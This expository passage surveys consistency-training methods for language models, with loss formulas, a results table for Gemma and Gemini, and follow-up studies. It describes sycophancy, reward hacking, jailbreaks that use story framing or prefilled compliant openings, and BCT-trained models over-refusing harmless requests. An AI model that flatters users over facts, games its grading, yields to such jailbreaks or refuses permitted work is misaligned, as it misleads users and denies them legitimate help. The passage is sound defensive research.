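A chatbot may answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one (sycophancy). It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when someone presents the request as a story or role-play (a jailbreak). *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance. Invariance here requires $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, where $g$ adds the user's opinion. This has the same form as Jin and Rinard's definition of stability, but with a change of wording instead of a small change to pixels.

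*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train language models for stability. Both use pairs of prompts: a clean prompt $c$ and a wrapped prompt $w$, which adds text to $c$ that pressures the model to agree with the user or disguises a harmful request.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the output. The model first answers the clean prompt. Training then raises the probability of that answer, $y$, after the wrapped prompt:

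$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid w), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before training. Activation consistency training (ACT), Irpan and colleagues' own method, works on the numbers that each layer passes to the next:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l} \big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(w) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(c) \big\|_2^2$$

The average is over the layers $l$ and the positions $t$ in the ending that both prompts share. Including all positions made training diverge.

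Irpan and colleagues trace these methods to consistency regularisation rather than to TRADES. The methods are structurally closer to FARE, because the reference comes from a frozen model and there is no separate accuracy term. People choose the wrappings in advance, much as Zheng and colleagues chose their noise, and neither method searches for the most damaging one.

The table shows results for two Google models. Separate copies of each model learned to resist sycophancy (first two columns of figures) and jailbreaks (last two). MMLU is a general knowledge test, and the last column counts harmless requests that look harmful:

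| Model and training | Resists a wrong suggestion | MMLU | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
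| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

BCT and ACT do about equally well against sycophancy on Gemma, but ACT has no clear effect on Gemini. BCT is far better against jailbreaks, but it makes Gemini refuse a quarter more of the harmless requests. The jailbreak training examples all had a refusal as the target, so nothing in the loss discouraged refusing too often. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce this problem.

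The jailbreak figures are also upper bounds on robustness, like accuracies under a fixed image attack. The test included some unfamiliar wrappings, but none that an attacker had developed against the trained model.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained such an attacker in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. In their method, the model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores each word of the answer. This minimises the KL divergence from the wrapped output to the clean one, whereas BCT in effect minimises it in the other direction. If the model gives a sycophantic answer a probability of 0.1 under pressure and the frozen copy gives it 0.001, BCT's divergence is 0.10 and theirs is 0.37. Their loss therefore penalises new bad answers more heavily. Sycophancy fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with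 11.2% for BCT, and the model withstood nearly 99% of the trained attacker's jailbreaks. The method also avoided most of BCT's side effects, which in one case included a 28-point drop on a mathematics test.

Matching activations can fail completely. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that start the model's reply with the first words of a compliant answer. BCT stopped all of them, while the losses of ACT and two similar methods gave almost no training signal, presumably because a language model processes text from left to right, so words added after the prompt can't alter its activations on the prompt.

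### When the reference is wrong, or the pressure is right

Consistency training assumes that the model's answer to the clean prompt is worth copying. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it isn't, the training could make a model consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, they therefore kept only prompts where the model refused the clean request, so accuracy came partly from this filter.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training with a bad reference. They first fine-tuned models to misbehave in specific ways. In models that already tended to confirm users' wrong arithmetic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT raised it by 10.0, although BCT's effect varied a lot between runs. Training spread the fault because the models' answers to clean prompts often contained it too.

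But the same methods reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking changes with the prompt, while agreeing with the user is consistent across prompts. If so, consistency training strengthens whatever behaviour, good or bad, the model already shows reliably.

Consistency training can also make models less responsive to correct suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small language models with BCT, ACT and two related methods. They tested hints on questions that the models got wrong without help, with each hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less often,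 and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

The training loss makes this likely, since a model can minimise the loss by ignoring every hint. Pang and colleagues objected that the outputs of robust image classifiers vary too little. Their objection matters more here, because a user's correction can be good evidence, and a model that ignores it is undesirably stable.

The learned stability also depended on the hint's position. In training, the hint always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. Putting hints in several places during BCT extended the protection to the end of the prompt, but on one model it halved the effect at the original position.

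They also tried to make BCT distinguish good hints from bad ones by using the correct labels to choose its targets. This mostly weakened BCT's effect, so the models followed both kinds of hint more often than after ordinary BCT. Gupta and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is a more promising approach. In 2026, Qian Wang and colleagues trained models with hints that were correct half the time and rewarded them for right answers, which makes the reward an accuracy term that needs labels. The models kept their performance when the hint was right.
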